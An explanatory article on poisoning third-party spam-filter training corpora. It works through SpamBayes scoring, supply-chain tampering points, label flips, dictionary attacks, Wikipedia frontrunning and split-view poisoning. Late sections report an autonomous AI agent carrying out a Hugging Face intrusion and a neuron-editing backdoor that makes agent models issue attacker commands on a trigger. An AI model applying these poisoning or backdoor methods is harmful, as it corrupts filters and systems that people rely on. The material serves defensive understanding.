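# Poisoned third-party training data in spam filters and the checks that catch it

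## How a spam filter learns from outside mail

A spam filter sorts incoming email into spam (unwanted bulk mail) and ham (legitimate mail). Early filters matched messages against keyword lists, but most filters now include at least one component that learns from examples. The filter's owner collects a corpus, a set of messages each labelled spam or ham, and a training program works out which properties of a message go with which label. Organisations that lack enough mail of their own often get part of the corpus from a supplier, which can be any outside party whose labelled mail they buy, license or download. The filter then depends partly on labels that nobody inside the organisation has checked, and someone who tampers with the supplier's mail can change how the filter behaves. Deliberate tampering of this kind is called data poisoning.

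### Labels, features and errors

A training program first reduces each message to features, which are properties it can count or measure, such as the words in the body, the sender's domain, the links and the number of recipients. It then uses the labelled examples to derive a rule that gives any new message a score. The filter's owner picks a threshold, and the combinations of features that score exactly at that threshold form the decision boundary between what the filter classifies as spam and what it classifies as ham.

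A false positive is ham that the filter calls spam, and a false negative is spam that it passes as ham. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. In *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models*, Zeynalov and Mammadli (2026) counted both errors for a working text-message filter, using 10,000 messages that phone carriers had flagged as spam and 10,000 that they had delivered. At a threshold of 0.30, the filter wrongly flagged 2,972 good messages and missed 744 spam messages. At 0.80, it wrongly flagged 1,024 and missed 4,292. The filter runs at 0.55, which gave 2,584 false positives and 912 false negatives. The developers picked that value on the same 20,000 messages, so live results are probably somewhat worse. For email, most people would rather see an advertisement than lose a contract, so owners usually set the threshold to avoid false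 positives.

People also have to label the mail, and they disagree about what counts as spam. One recipient deletes a conference invitation that another was waiting for. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), a benchmark study of email classification, found human labelling errors in public test sets and described the spam label as highly subjective. A corpus that nobody has poisoned therefore still contains some wrong labels, so a handful of them is not evidence of an attack.

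Filters also lose accuracy as mail changes. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) describes concept drift as a change in P(x, y), the joint probability of features x and labels y. The mix of messages can change, as when a campaign starts to advertise a new web address. The label that goes with the same features can also change, as when phrases that once appeared only in real parcel notices start to appear in phishing, mail that imitates a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. In tests reported in *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), older text-message filters lost much of their accuracy on the latest spam.

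Spam filters are usually kept current by periodic retraining on fresh mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a 2008 paper by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues on attacks against a real filter, assumes an organisation that retrains about once a week. Some of the new labels come from recipients who report mistakes. Others arrive with the supplier's next delivery, so a firm that uses outside mail has to decide each time whether to accept it.

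### From word counts to a verdict in SpamBayes

SpamBayes is an open-source filter from the early 2000s whose arithmetic anyone can follow by hand. Nelson and colleagues point out that BogoFilter and the learned part of SpamAssassin, two other open-source filters, use the same learning algorithm and differ mainly in how they split a message into tokens. The features are these tokens, which are mostly words, along with pieces of the headers and links.

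Suppose a company trains SpamBayes on 100,000 messages, 60,000 that it collected itself and 40,000 from a supplier. Half of each part is spam. One spam campaign advertises a web domain, which SpamBayes treats as a token. Six ham messages also contain the domain because staff forwarded the advertisement to colleagues.

| | Firm's own mail | Supplier's mail | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
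| Ham messages | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Spam containing the token | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Ham containing the token | 6 | 0 | 6 |

**The raw token score.** SpamBayes needs four counts for a token w: the number of spam messages N_S, the number of ham messages N_H, and the numbers of each that contain the token, N_S(w) and N_H(w). The raw score is

`P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))`

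For the campaign's token, this gives 50,000 × 600 / (50,000 × 600 + 50,000 × 6) = 600/606, or about 0.990. The formula compares the share of spam that contains the token with the share of ham that contains it. Robinson, who set out the method in the 2003 article *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, wanted this comparison because one person's inbox may be 10% spam and another's 90%. He preferred to judge a message on its own features, as if spam and ham were equally common.

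**Smoothing.** A token that has appeared in one spam message and no ham gets a raw score of 1.0, which is far too confident on one observation. Robinson's correction mixes the raw score with a prior guess x, the score a token should have before any evidence about it. The weight of the guess is s, and N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the token:

`f(w) = (s × x + N(w) × P(w)) / (s + N(w))`

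He suggests starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5. The token from a single spam message then scores 0.75 instead of 1.0, and an unknown token scores 0.5. Smoothing barely changes the score of the campaign's token because that score is based on 606 messages. It becomes (0.5 + 600) / 607, or about 0.989, which still rounds to 0.99.

With only its own mail, the firm would have had 100 spam and 6 ham messages containing the token, for a smoothed score of about 0.94. The supplier's 500 messages raise the score to 0.99 and make up five-sixths of the firm's spam evidence about this campaign.

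**The message score.** When a new message arrives, SpamBayes takes the tokens whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and keeps at most 150. It combines the scores of these n tokens with a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate tests. Multiply the n values of f(w) together and call the natural logarithm of the product −m. Then

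`H = 1 − χ²(2m)`

where χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Because 2n is always even, this reduces to a sum that a pocket calculator can handle:

`H = e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(n−1)/(n−1)!)`

H falls close to 0 when the message has many tokens typical of ham. The same calculation with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w) gives S, which falls close to 0 when the message has many tokens typical of spam. The final score is

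`I = (1 + H − S) / 2`

It runs from 0 for ham to 1 for spam. (The letters follow Robinson and Nelson and colleagues. SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, the project's own notes on its mathematics, uses H and S the other way round.)

For example, a message might have only three telling tokens, with the campaign's domain scoring 0.989 and the others 0.95 and 0.90. H is then 0.999, S is 0.003, and the message score is 0.998. If a token typical of the firm's ham, scoring 0.20, replaces the one at 0.90, H drops to 0.765, S rises to 0.017, and the message score falls to 0.874.

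Nelson and colleagues give the SpamBayes default thresholds as 0.15 and 0.9. A score up to 0.15 means ham, a score above 0.9 means spam, and anything between is "unsure". So the first of the two messages goes to the spam folder and the second is unsure, because of one token. The thresholds are lopsided because false positives do more harm than false negatives. Other releases may have used different values, since Baxter (2003) quoted a ham cut-off of 0.20 in *changing various Options settings* on the project's mailing list. The example firm uses 0.15 and 0.9.

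Computing H and S separately makes the unsure band useful, because strong tokens of both kinds push both numbers close to 0 and the score lands near 0.5. Robinson's example is a friend who forwards a spam message in order to talk about it. SpamBayes's original scheme tended to give nearly every message an extreme score, including some that it misclassified. However, Nelson and colleagues count ham in the unsure folder as nearly as bad for the user as ham in the spam folder, since someone still has to look for it.

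### Why firms use outside corpora, and which ones exist

A firm can start a filter with very little mail. According to the SpamBayes project's FAQ (2009), users could expect the filter to be right most of the time after training on about 20 spam and 20 ham messages. But a small mail stream contains fewer spam campaigns. The example firm met one campaign 100 times and its supplier met it 500 times, and the supplier will also have seen campaigns that the firm has not. Resources also matter, according to *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (Roychoudhury and Veldanda, 2023). Companies such as Google and Microsoft can train filters in-house, while smaller organisations may train their own model but rely on open corpora or third parties to collect and process the data.

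Legitimate mail, or ham, is harder to get than spam because companies keep their correspondence private. This is partly why research has relied so heavily on the Enron corpus, a collection of employee email from the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A federal regulator made the emails public while investigating the company.

The 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus, made for an evaluation at the Text Retrieval Conference, builds on that mail and is the largest of the well-known public sets with a published count. It contains 92,189 messages, 52,790 spam and 39,399 ham, according to the University of Waterloo's *About the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus*. Its makers settled the labels through repeated rounds of adjudication, and the download includes an index that lists the messages chronologically with their labels. Nelson and colleagues chose it for their experiments partly because its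 makers had taken care that the added spam showed no obvious signs of coming from another source. There are also TREC corpora for 2006 and 2007.

The SpamAssassin public corpus is much smaller and slightly older. Its maintainer assembled its 6,047 messages, about 31% of them spam, in 2002 and 2003 from public forums, newsletters and his own mail. It separates 250 messages of "hard" ham, which resemble spam in their formatting and phrasing, from 3,900 easier ones. In March 2005, according to the corpus's revision history, the maintainer removed a message from the spam folder because it was really ham. The error had gone uncorrected for about two years, even though the set was small, public and sorted by hand. Some copies of the corpus have less documentation than the original. The *Dataset Card for the SpamAssassin public mail corpus*, on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the licence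 as unknown and leaves the fields on annotators and curators blank.

Researchers still train on this old mail. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) used Enron mail and Ling-Spam, another public email set. Sets more than twenty years old are mainly useful for practice and comparison when building a filter for 2026 mail.

Combining two mail collections can mislead a filter even when no attacker is involved. Several early SpamBayes users trained on current spam and old ham, and the filter treated any message with a 2001 date as ham. The project advised taking spam and ham from the same sources, in roughly equal numbers. The example firm's corpus meets this condition reasonably well. A token that appears in all of the supplier's mail and nowhere else would occur in 20,000 spam and 20,000 ham messages, score 0.5, and drop out of the calculation.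 If the supplier had delivered only spam, every quirk of its mail system would count as evidence of spam.

### What SpamAssassin accepts

SpamAssassin has had to write down what makes outside mail acceptable, because it sets the points for its rules by testing them on mail from volunteers. The corpus policy that SpamAssassin (2004) published has four requirements for the mail itself:

- People must verify by hand that each message is spam or ham. A SpamAssassin guide that expands on the policy allows contributors to pre-sort with a filter, provided they look through the result afterwards. Without that step the new filter would inherit the old one's mistakes.
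- Contributors should avoid spam older than six months and ham older than 18 months, and preferably keep ham under 12.
- The ham must be representative, and include commercial mail, business discussions and newsletters that people signed up for.
- Some mail stays out because it would skew the results, such as viruses, misdirected bounces, and mailing lists about spam, whose ham is full of quoted spam.

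Contributors should also sign a licence agreement with the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts the project. No public corpus described above, including SpamAssassin's own, would pass the age limit today.

The policy deals more with careless contributors than dishonest ones. SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, which documents the scoring procedure as of version 3.1, describes a corpus of about a million messages from about 15 people. The volunteers ran the tests on their own machines and sent in only the logs. Others occasionally checked the logs for obvious mistakes, but the page calls the arrangement "largely a trust system". In 2026 SpamAssassin still based its rule updates partly on spam and anonymised ham that volunteers contributed.

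### How current filters differ

Most filters now in use combine a learned score like that of SpamBayes with other checks. Rspamd, an open-source filter for mail servers, runs many checks on each message, and each check that matches adds or subtracts points. By default, it adds a spam header at 6 points and rejects the message at 15. In a worked example from its documentation, a message collects 11.50 points for such things as failed sender authentication, a capitalised subject line and a link to a blocklisted domain. The Bayes component, which learns from labelled mail much as SpamBayes does, puts the probability of spam at 95% and adds 3.38 points. The total is 14.88, so the message gets the header. If the Bayes component had put the probability at 0%, it would have subtracted 3 points, and the message would still have got the header with 8.50. At 100%, it would have added 5.1 points, and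 the message would have been rejected with 16.60. Bad training of the Bayes component could therefore have changed whether this message was rejected or only marked, but could not have let it through unmarked. It could do that for a message that gets few points from the other checks.

Some spam filters now use neural networks alongside word counts. A neural network adjusts many internal weights until its output matches the labels, so an administrator has no table in which to look up a single token. According to the June 2026 manual for SpamAssassin's neural-network plugin, the plugin needs at least 100 spam and 100 ham messages before it makes predictions, and by default it rebuilds its network after every 100 messages it learns. Rspamd's network is off by default. According to Rspamd's *Neural network module*, it keeps spam and ham in equal proportion during training and periodically discards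 the old network and starts a new one, so that old data stops influencing the results.

The newer approach is to fine-tune a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a lot of general text and training it further on labelled messages. Zeynalov and Mammadli did this with DeBERTa, a model with 86 million weights, on about 35,000 text messages, and compared it with a simpler classifier that weighs words and word pairs. A randomly chosen spam message scored higher than a randomly chosen delivered one 90% of the time with DeBERTa and 87% with the simpler classifier. The gain is modest, and both figures may be too high, since near-copies of one message could be in both the training and the test data. Google reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* (December 2024) that its own language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, let Gmail block 20% more spam than before.

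A general-purpose language model can also classify mail without any training on the firm's corpus. Rspamd has an optional plugin, off by default, that sends only doubtful messages to such a model. One of the plugin's settings uses the model's verdicts as training labels for Rspamd's Bayes component. Rspamd can also optionally train the Bayes component on its own verdicts, using messages whose total score is high or low enough. Neither method requires a person to check the labels.

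### Terms for tampering and for the checks

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | The share of all training messages that the attacker added or altered. In the example firm's corpus, 1,000 such messages make a rate of 1%. |
| Label flip | A change of a message's label from spam to ham or the reverse, with the text left alone. |
| Planted message | A message that the attacker wrote or edited and added to the corpus. |
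| Targeted poisoning | Poisoning meant to change the verdict on chosen senders, campaigns or messages only. |
| Trigger | A pattern planted in training data that makes the filter err only when the pattern appears. Another name for such poisoning is a backdoor. |
| Checksum | A short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. Any change to the file changes it. |
| Digital signature | A value made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who vouched for a file and that it is unchanged. |
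| Tampering before or after signing | Changes made before or after the supplier fixes the corpus with a checksum or signature. |
| Provenance record | A record of where a message and its label came from, who handled them and what they changed. |
| Trusted set | A small collection of messages whose labels the filter's owner has checked and whose storage the supplier cannot reach. |
| Label distribution | The shares of spam and ham in a corpus or in part of one. In the example firm's corpus it is half and half in both parts. |

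## Where an attacker can tamper with a supplier's corpus

The supplier's 40,000 messages pass through at least five places before the example firm trains on them, and an attacker needs access to only one. A signature check catches tampering that happens after the supplier signs the file, because the file no longer matches the signature. It misses earlier tampering because the supplier has signed the altered version.

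| Place | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can change | Before or after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail collection and labelling | A way to send mail to the supplier's sources, or a role in labelling it | The text of planted messages, and the labels that the role covers | Before |
| The supplier's storage and build process | A login on the supplier's systems | Any message, header or label | Before |
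| Publishing host or mirror | The publishing account, or control of the server | The whole file | After, unless the same system also signs |
| Download | A position on the network, or a web domain that the corpus refers to | Data in transit, or the content behind a link | After |
| The buyer's storage and import script | A login on the firm's systems, or code that the firm runs | Anything in the corpus, including the firm's own mail | After |

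In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies tell organisations that use third-party data that they must make sure the data is sound when it arrives and that nobody can compromise it later.

### Mail collection and labelling

A supplier has to collect mail from sources that outsiders can write to, since spam comes from spammers. Some ham comes from open sources too. Anyone who could post to the public forums that fed the SpamAssassin corpus had a chance of getting a message they wrote into it, though the maintainer chose the label.

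To influence labels, an attacker needs to take part in the labelling, for example as an annotator, as a volunteer who contributes sorted mail, or through a batch of mail accounts whose spam reports the supplier counts. A single volunteer can have a large influence. About 15 volunteers once tested SpamAssassin's rules, so each supplied on average about 7% of the evidence.

If a supplier copies a live source on a schedule, an attacker whose edits are quickly removed can still poison the copy by timing them well. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could work on Wikipedia, whose text goes into many training sets for language models. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but the training sets use a copy of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes on the 1st and the 20th of each month. A bad edit that is live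 when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy for good, even if a volunteer removes it from the website ten minutes later. The paper calls this frontrunning.

The attacker has to know when the program will reach a given article, and a full copy of the English edition takes nearly a day. However, the program goes through the articles in the order of their ID numbers and at nearly the same speed each time, and Wikipedia publishes the start time. The attacker can therefore predict the time t from the previous copy:

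`t ≈ t₀ + (t_prev − t₀_prev)`

Here t₀ is the start of the new copy, t₀_prev is the start of the previous one, and t_prev is when the program reached the article during that previous copy. If the program reached the article nine hours after the start last time, the attacker expects the same this time. Wikipedia does not list t_prev, but Carlini and colleagues could estimate it to within 27 minutes on average by checking the edit history to see which edits made it into the previous copy. Most of their predictions of when the program would reach an article in the next copy were within about half an hour.

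An attacker who allows for both errors can place an edit within about an hour of the copy, and about 32% of bad edits survive longer than an hour. The researchers estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get bad text into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves and expected that editing limits and IP address bans would keep a real attacker well below these numbers.

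A supplier that exports its labelled mail on a fixed day has the same weakness. Suppose the example firm's supplier exports at midnight on the last day of the month, and its staff review disputed labels every morning. If someone files a batch of false "not spam" reports at 11 p.m. that day, the export will include those labels because staff won't review them until the next morning. The supplier then signs the export without knowing that it contains false labels.

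An attacker may also be able to impersonate a contributor. Carlini and colleagues point to earlier cases in which attackers bought expired domains to take over the email addresses on them. If a volunteer lets a domain lapse, whoever buys it could send labelled mail to the supplier in the volunteer's name.

### The supplier's storage and build process

An intruder on the supplier's systems can change labels directly, without fooling the labellers. In the SpamAssassin corpus, a message's label is the folder that holds it, so moving a file from the spam folder to the ham folder flips the label. The 2005 TREC corpus keeps its labels in an index file, so changing one entry is enough. A checksum would detect either change only if it covered the labels as well as the message.

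An attacker's changes at this stage can look like maintenance. According to the revision history of the SpamAssassin corpus, its maintainer replaced a placeholder hostname in the headers, removed markup that his own filter had added, and deleted quite a few duplicates, a German message and three messages with malicious JavaScript. He made most of these changes after the first release. Because he recorded them, a user can compare the old and new versions and account for many of the differences. If the example firm's supplier keeps no such history, nobody can tell later whether someone at the supplier or an intruder made a given edit.

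The supplier may also have taken some of its mail from someone else. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download the largest image datasets whole, and that smaller datasets consist almost entirely of images from the large ones. Tampering with a large dataset can therefore affect people who have never heard of that dataset. Similarly, a supplier that adds legitimate mail from a public corpus or a partner to its own corpus passes on any faults in that mail under its own signature.

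### Why a compromised supplier is worse than hostile mail

A spammer can also try to poison a filter without access to the supplier, by sending it mail and waiting for the next retraining. Nelson and colleagues tested this kind of attack on SpamBayes in 2008. Their attacker could write message bodies but not headers, and every attack message went into training as spam.

Within those limits, the attacker can only push words towards spam. By filling the attack mail with the vocabulary of ordinary business letters, for instance, they can make the filter distrust real business letters. They cannot make the domain of their own spam campaign look like ham, because that takes messages with a ham label. (The second limit is weaker for a firm whose filter trains on its own verdicts, as Rspamd optionally does, because an attack message that scores low enough goes in as ham.)

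An intruder at the supplier can set ham labels directly and write any header, including those that the receiving mail server adds, such as the relay that delivered the message and the result of sender authentication. In real mail, a spammer can put a bank's name in the From line but normally cannot make the recipient's server record that the message passed authentication for the bank's domain. In the supplier's file, that record is text the intruder can write, so a planted message can match genuine ham from a chosen sender in every feature the filter uses.

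The intruder can also delete messages. Removing the supplier's 500 messages from the campaign in the example firm's corpus lowers the score of the campaign's domain from 0.99 back to 0.94. The change is small, but it leaves no bad message for anyone to find.

The intruder can also do all of this in bulk. The supplier provides 40% of the corpus, so the poisoning rate could in principle reach 40%. Someone who sends hostile mail instead has to get each message delivered and then into the training set.

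Roychoudhury and Veldanda assumed an attacker who could change the training data directly. They appended a quotation to a tenth of the spam in their training set and relabeled those messages as ham, so the filter learned to let through spam that ends with the quotation. They point out that attackers in earlier work could influence the training data only through mail they sent to the filter.

### The publishing host, the mirror and the download

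The supplier uploads the finished corpus to a host, and other sites may keep copies, called mirrors. Anyone who gains control of the publishing account can replace the file or add a new version. A mirror's operator can do the same to everyone who downloads from that mirror. Some suppliers use one system to build, sign and publish the file. An intruder on that system can get a tampered file signed, and checking the signature will not reveal the change, just as it does not reveal tampering at an earlier stage.

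An attacker on the network between host and buyer can alter the file in transit if the connection is unencrypted. An attacker can also tamper with a corpus that links to content instead of containing it. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the images take up too much space or belong to other people. Each user downloads the images from those addresses. Whoever owns a listed domain can change what it serves, and an attacker can buy a domain that has expired.

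Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address. They examined ten such datasets. For 60 dollars, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M, two sets of captioned pictures from the web. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than 1,000 dollars.

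The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset to find out whether anyone still downloaded it. They logged the requests, answered each with a "not found" error, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

This attack is weaker than a break-in at the supplier because the attacker controls the images but not the captions. It still worked in a simulation in which the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The model then gave a chosen image the wrong label the researchers intended in 60% of cases.

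Those prices and percentages date from 2022 and 2023, and some of the datasets have improved since. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, which lets users discard any image that has changed. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the download program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But the May 2024 version of the paper does not list COYO-700M among the six, and three large datasets were released without hashes after the paper first appeared. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners described both attacks as "viable threats" in their guidance and advised organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data to avoid it until there is better infrastructure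 for deciding what to trust.

The public spam corpora from SpamAssassin and TREC contain the messages themselves, so nobody can swap a message by buying a domain. But the domains that the messages link to can change hands after the mail was collected. In January 2006, the maintainer of the SpamAssassin corpus passed on a user's report that 41 ham messages linking to www.countermoon.com now matched SURBL, a blocklist of web domains that appear in spam. The mail dated from 2003 or earlier, and the user thought the domain might have changed hands since.

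A checksum would have shown no difference, because nobody had altered the corpus. But a filter that looked up links on the blocklist during training would have learned from 41 ham messages that a SURBL match can be innocent. The maintainer had already warned against live lookups for another reason. An earlier downloader might have reported the corpus's messages to the blocklists. An attacker could do that on purpose, making legitimate senders in a well-known corpus look like spammers to anyone who trains with live lookups.

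The example firm's filter treats a domain as a plain token and doesn't look anything up, but a change of owner can still affect it. A domain that appears in 41 ham messages and no spam gets a SpamBayes score of 0.5 / 42, or about 0.01. A spammer who buys that domain inherits the score, so every message that links to it starts with strong evidence of being ham. The buyer doesn't need access to the supplier, only a copy of the corpus or a good guess about which old domains are in it.

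### The buyer's storage and import script

According to the NSA, a buyer has to protect the data against insiders and intruders as soon as it receives the data. An intruder can reach more at this stage than at any earlier one, because the example firm keeps its own mail alongside the supplier's. If the firm checks the file only when it arrives, it will not notice changes made later.

The training job may receive altered data even if the stored file is intact. An import script reads the supplier's files, converts the labels to numbers, cleans up the text and drops messages it cannot read. An attacker who changes a line or two of this script could make it swap the labels of messages from one sender, or skip all spam that mentions a certain domain, and the supplier's file would still match its signature.

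Import scripts can change a corpus a great deal without any attacker. Roychoudhury and Veldanda started with 1,897 spam and 4,150 ham messages from the SpamAssassin corpus. Excluding what they call null samples left 1,045 spam and 4,031 ham messages. This removed 45% of the spam but only 3% of the ham, and reduced the share of spam from 31% to 21%. A firm that saw such a loss would probably blame a file format, and would usually be right, so it could mistake an attacker's deletions for an import error.

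Some datasets have come with their own import code. A Hugging Face dataset could once include a Python script that ran on the user's machine when the user loaded the data. The company first made users agree to this explicitly, then removed the feature in July 2025, according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running programs on someone else's computer.) The example firm takes the same risk if it runs a loader that its supplier sends with the mail. An attacker who controls the supplier could then run programs on the machine that holds the firm's own corpus, and would no longer be limited to 40% of the messages.

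### Observed attacks and demonstrations

The observed attack closest to the example firm's problem was on Google, where spammers have reportedly marked large amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead the filter. This is label tampering at the collection stage, but it went through feedback from the filter's own users, not a supplier's corpus. The other observed cases here concern software and general datasets.

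On November 17, 2026, someone released two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, under its official name on the Python Package Index, the publishing host from which most Python programmers install their software. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the added code collected passwords and access keys each time Python started. The rest of the package worked as usual. The index quarantined the first version, but the attacker still uploaded the second. The package had more than 192,000 downloads a month. A firm that trained its filter in an affected Python environment would have exposed the credentials for its mail storage, even if it never used the toolkit.

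In July 2026, intruders got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. The attack began with a malicious dataset in the company's data-processing pipeline, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production*. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion. The intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with the public datasets, so the attacker came close to the publishing stage without, as far as anyone knows, altering a corpus that others would train on.

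Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning. They searched for domains whose owners and images had both changed since the dataset came out. In a set of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one such domain, bought by a domain speculator who returned an advertisement for every image. In LAION-400M, they found none up to August 2022. The search covered only these two datasets, so it gives little evidence about others and none about mail.

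The demonstrations go further. They include Roychoudhury and Veldanda's poisoned filter, the split-view simulation and the Wikipedia estimates, in which the researchers worked on their own copies or only made calculations. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes another, a Microsoft technique called Lazarus. The researchers edited fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a finished model, which then issued an attacker's command whenever a trigger, such as a change of date, appeared. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in an attack.

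In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe a related danger for AI agents that write code, in which poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution. For a spam filter, this would mean that a bad corpus or model from outside could compromise the training machine as well as the filter's verdicts.

Lazarus requires only write access to the stored model, not poisoned training data. An attacker could get that access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. An intruder with the same access to the example firm's systems could change the filter without touching the corpus. SpamBayes keeps its token counts in a database, and if someone changes the entry for a campaign's domain from 600 spam and 6 ham messages to 6 spam and 600 ham, the domain's score drops from 0.99 to about 0.01.

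## How flipped labels and planted messages change the filter

An attacker who can edit the filter's stored counts changes its verdicts immediately, while one who can only change the training data has to wait for the next training run. The effect then depends on which labels they flip and which messages they plant. A few hundred well-chosen messages can change the filter more than thousands of random ones.

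### What the attacker wants

Nelson and colleagues classify attacks on a learning system by three properties. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack only sends messages to a trained filter to see which get through. An integrity violation lets spam pass as ham, and an availability violation sends ham to the spam folder. An indiscriminate attack degrades the filter on a broad range of mail, and a targeted attack affects only one kind.

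Data poisoning is always causative, meaning it acts through the training data, so the attacker chooses whether to let spam through or block ham, and whether to affect all mail or only some of it. Triggers need a separate row because the attacker decides after training which messages the filter will misclassify.

| Aim | Typical change to the corpus | What the filter's owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Let spam through | Ham labels on many kinds of spam | More spam in every inbox |
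| Block legitimate mail | Spam-labelled messages full of ordinary business words | Business mail in the spam folder |
| Change the verdict on a chosen sender, campaign or message | Flips or planted messages confined to that target | Errors on one campaign or correspondent, and normal results elsewhere |
| Plant a trigger | A pattern added to spam that carries a ham label | Nothing, until spam with the pattern arrives |

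Blocking legitimate mail can help a spammer too. Nelson and colleagues point out that a user who keeps finding real mail in the spam folder will eventually turn the filter off, which lets all the spam in. Blocking can also help a company that wants a competitor to miss messages about a contract both are bidding on.

### Flipping one campaign's labels

In the example firm's corpus, the supplier provided 500 of the 600 spam messages with the campaign's domain, and 6 ham messages also contain it. Suppose an intruder at the supplier flips the labels of those 500 messages before the supplier signs the file. The domain now appears in 100 spam and 506 ham messages. The corpus as a whole has 49,500 spam and 50,500 ham messages, so the raw score is

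`P(w) = 50,500 × 100 / (50,500 × 100 + 49,500 × 506) ≈ 0.168`

Smoothing hardly changes it, because 606 messages contain the domain. The score has fallen from 0.99 to 0.17 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and the share of spam in the corpus has gone from 50% to 49.5%. Fewer flips have a smaller effect:

| Labels flipped | Poisoning rate | Spam with the domain | Ham with the domain | Domain's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
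| 0 | 0% | 600 | 6 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 500 | 106 | 0.83 |
| 300 | 0.3% | 300 | 306 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.5% | 100 | 506 | 0.17 |

With 300 flips, SpamBayes ignores the domain because its score lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With 500, the domain counts as evidence of ham.

Flipping a message's label changes the score more than deleting the message, because a flip removes it from the spam count and adds it to the ham count. Deleting the 500 messages would lower the score only to 0.94. An attacker who could add ham but not change existing labels would need to plant about 3,160 messages containing the domain to lower its score to 0.17, since the 600 spam messages would remain.

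The domain is only one token in a message. If the other two telling tokens keep their scores of 0.95 and 0.90, the fall in the domain's score lowers the message score from 0.998 to 0.80. That is in the unsure band, so the spammer has gained something, but the message still doesn't reach the inbox.

However, the scores of the other tokens usually fall too. Spammers send a campaign from a template, so its messages share a product name, a greeting, a sign-off and perhaps an odd spelling. Flipping a message's label moves every token in it from the spam count to the ham count. Suppose three tokens of the template, including the domain, appear in exactly the same 606 messages. All three go from 0.99 to 0.17, and the score of a message that contains them falls from 1.00 to 0.06, so SpamBayes delivers it as ham. With ten such tokens, the score would be about 0.01. The attacker doesn't need to know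 which words the filter relies on, because flipping the label changes the counts for every word in the message.

Scores barely change for words that the campaign shares with other mail. If "the" appears in 30,000 spam and 30,000 ham messages, its score stays at 0.50. The score of a word such as "offer", found in 10,000 spam messages (including the 500) and 2,000 ham messages, falls from 0.83 to 0.79. The filter therefore treats other spam almost as before.

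The firm's own mail limits the damage, because the intruder cannot flip its labels. If the firm itself had received 500 of the campaign's messages, it would have 500 spam and 506 ham messages with the domain after the attack. The domain would score 0.50 and drop out of the calculation. So the attack works best on campaigns that the firm has rarely seen, which are the reason it uses outside mail.

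### Planting spam to block legitimate mail

An attacker who can only get messages into the corpus with a spam label can still raise the scores of the words in them. Nelson and colleagues worked out that this attacker gains by including every word the victim's legitimate mail might contain. In SpamBayes, adding one word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail would use a whole dictionary, while one who knows which message they want to block needs only the words in that message.

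To test the dictionary attack, the researchers drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from the 2005 TREC corpus. They added attack messages labelled as spam, retrained the filter, and measured how it treated ham it had not seen. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups.

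With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham but had only a marginal effect on spam. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on. The Usenet list did more harm than the dictionary because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in real mail.

A calculation with invented counts shows why so few messages are enough. Suppose "invoice" appears in 50 ham and 5 spam messages in a training set of 5,000 of each, which gives it a score of 0.10. After 101 attack messages containing the word are added as spam, it appears in 106 spam messages and scores 0.67. The same attack raises the score of a name that appears in a single ham message from 0.25 to 0.99. Words common in both kinds of mail stay near 0.5. The attack therefore most affects the unusual words that used to mark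 a message as ham, such as the names of clients and products.

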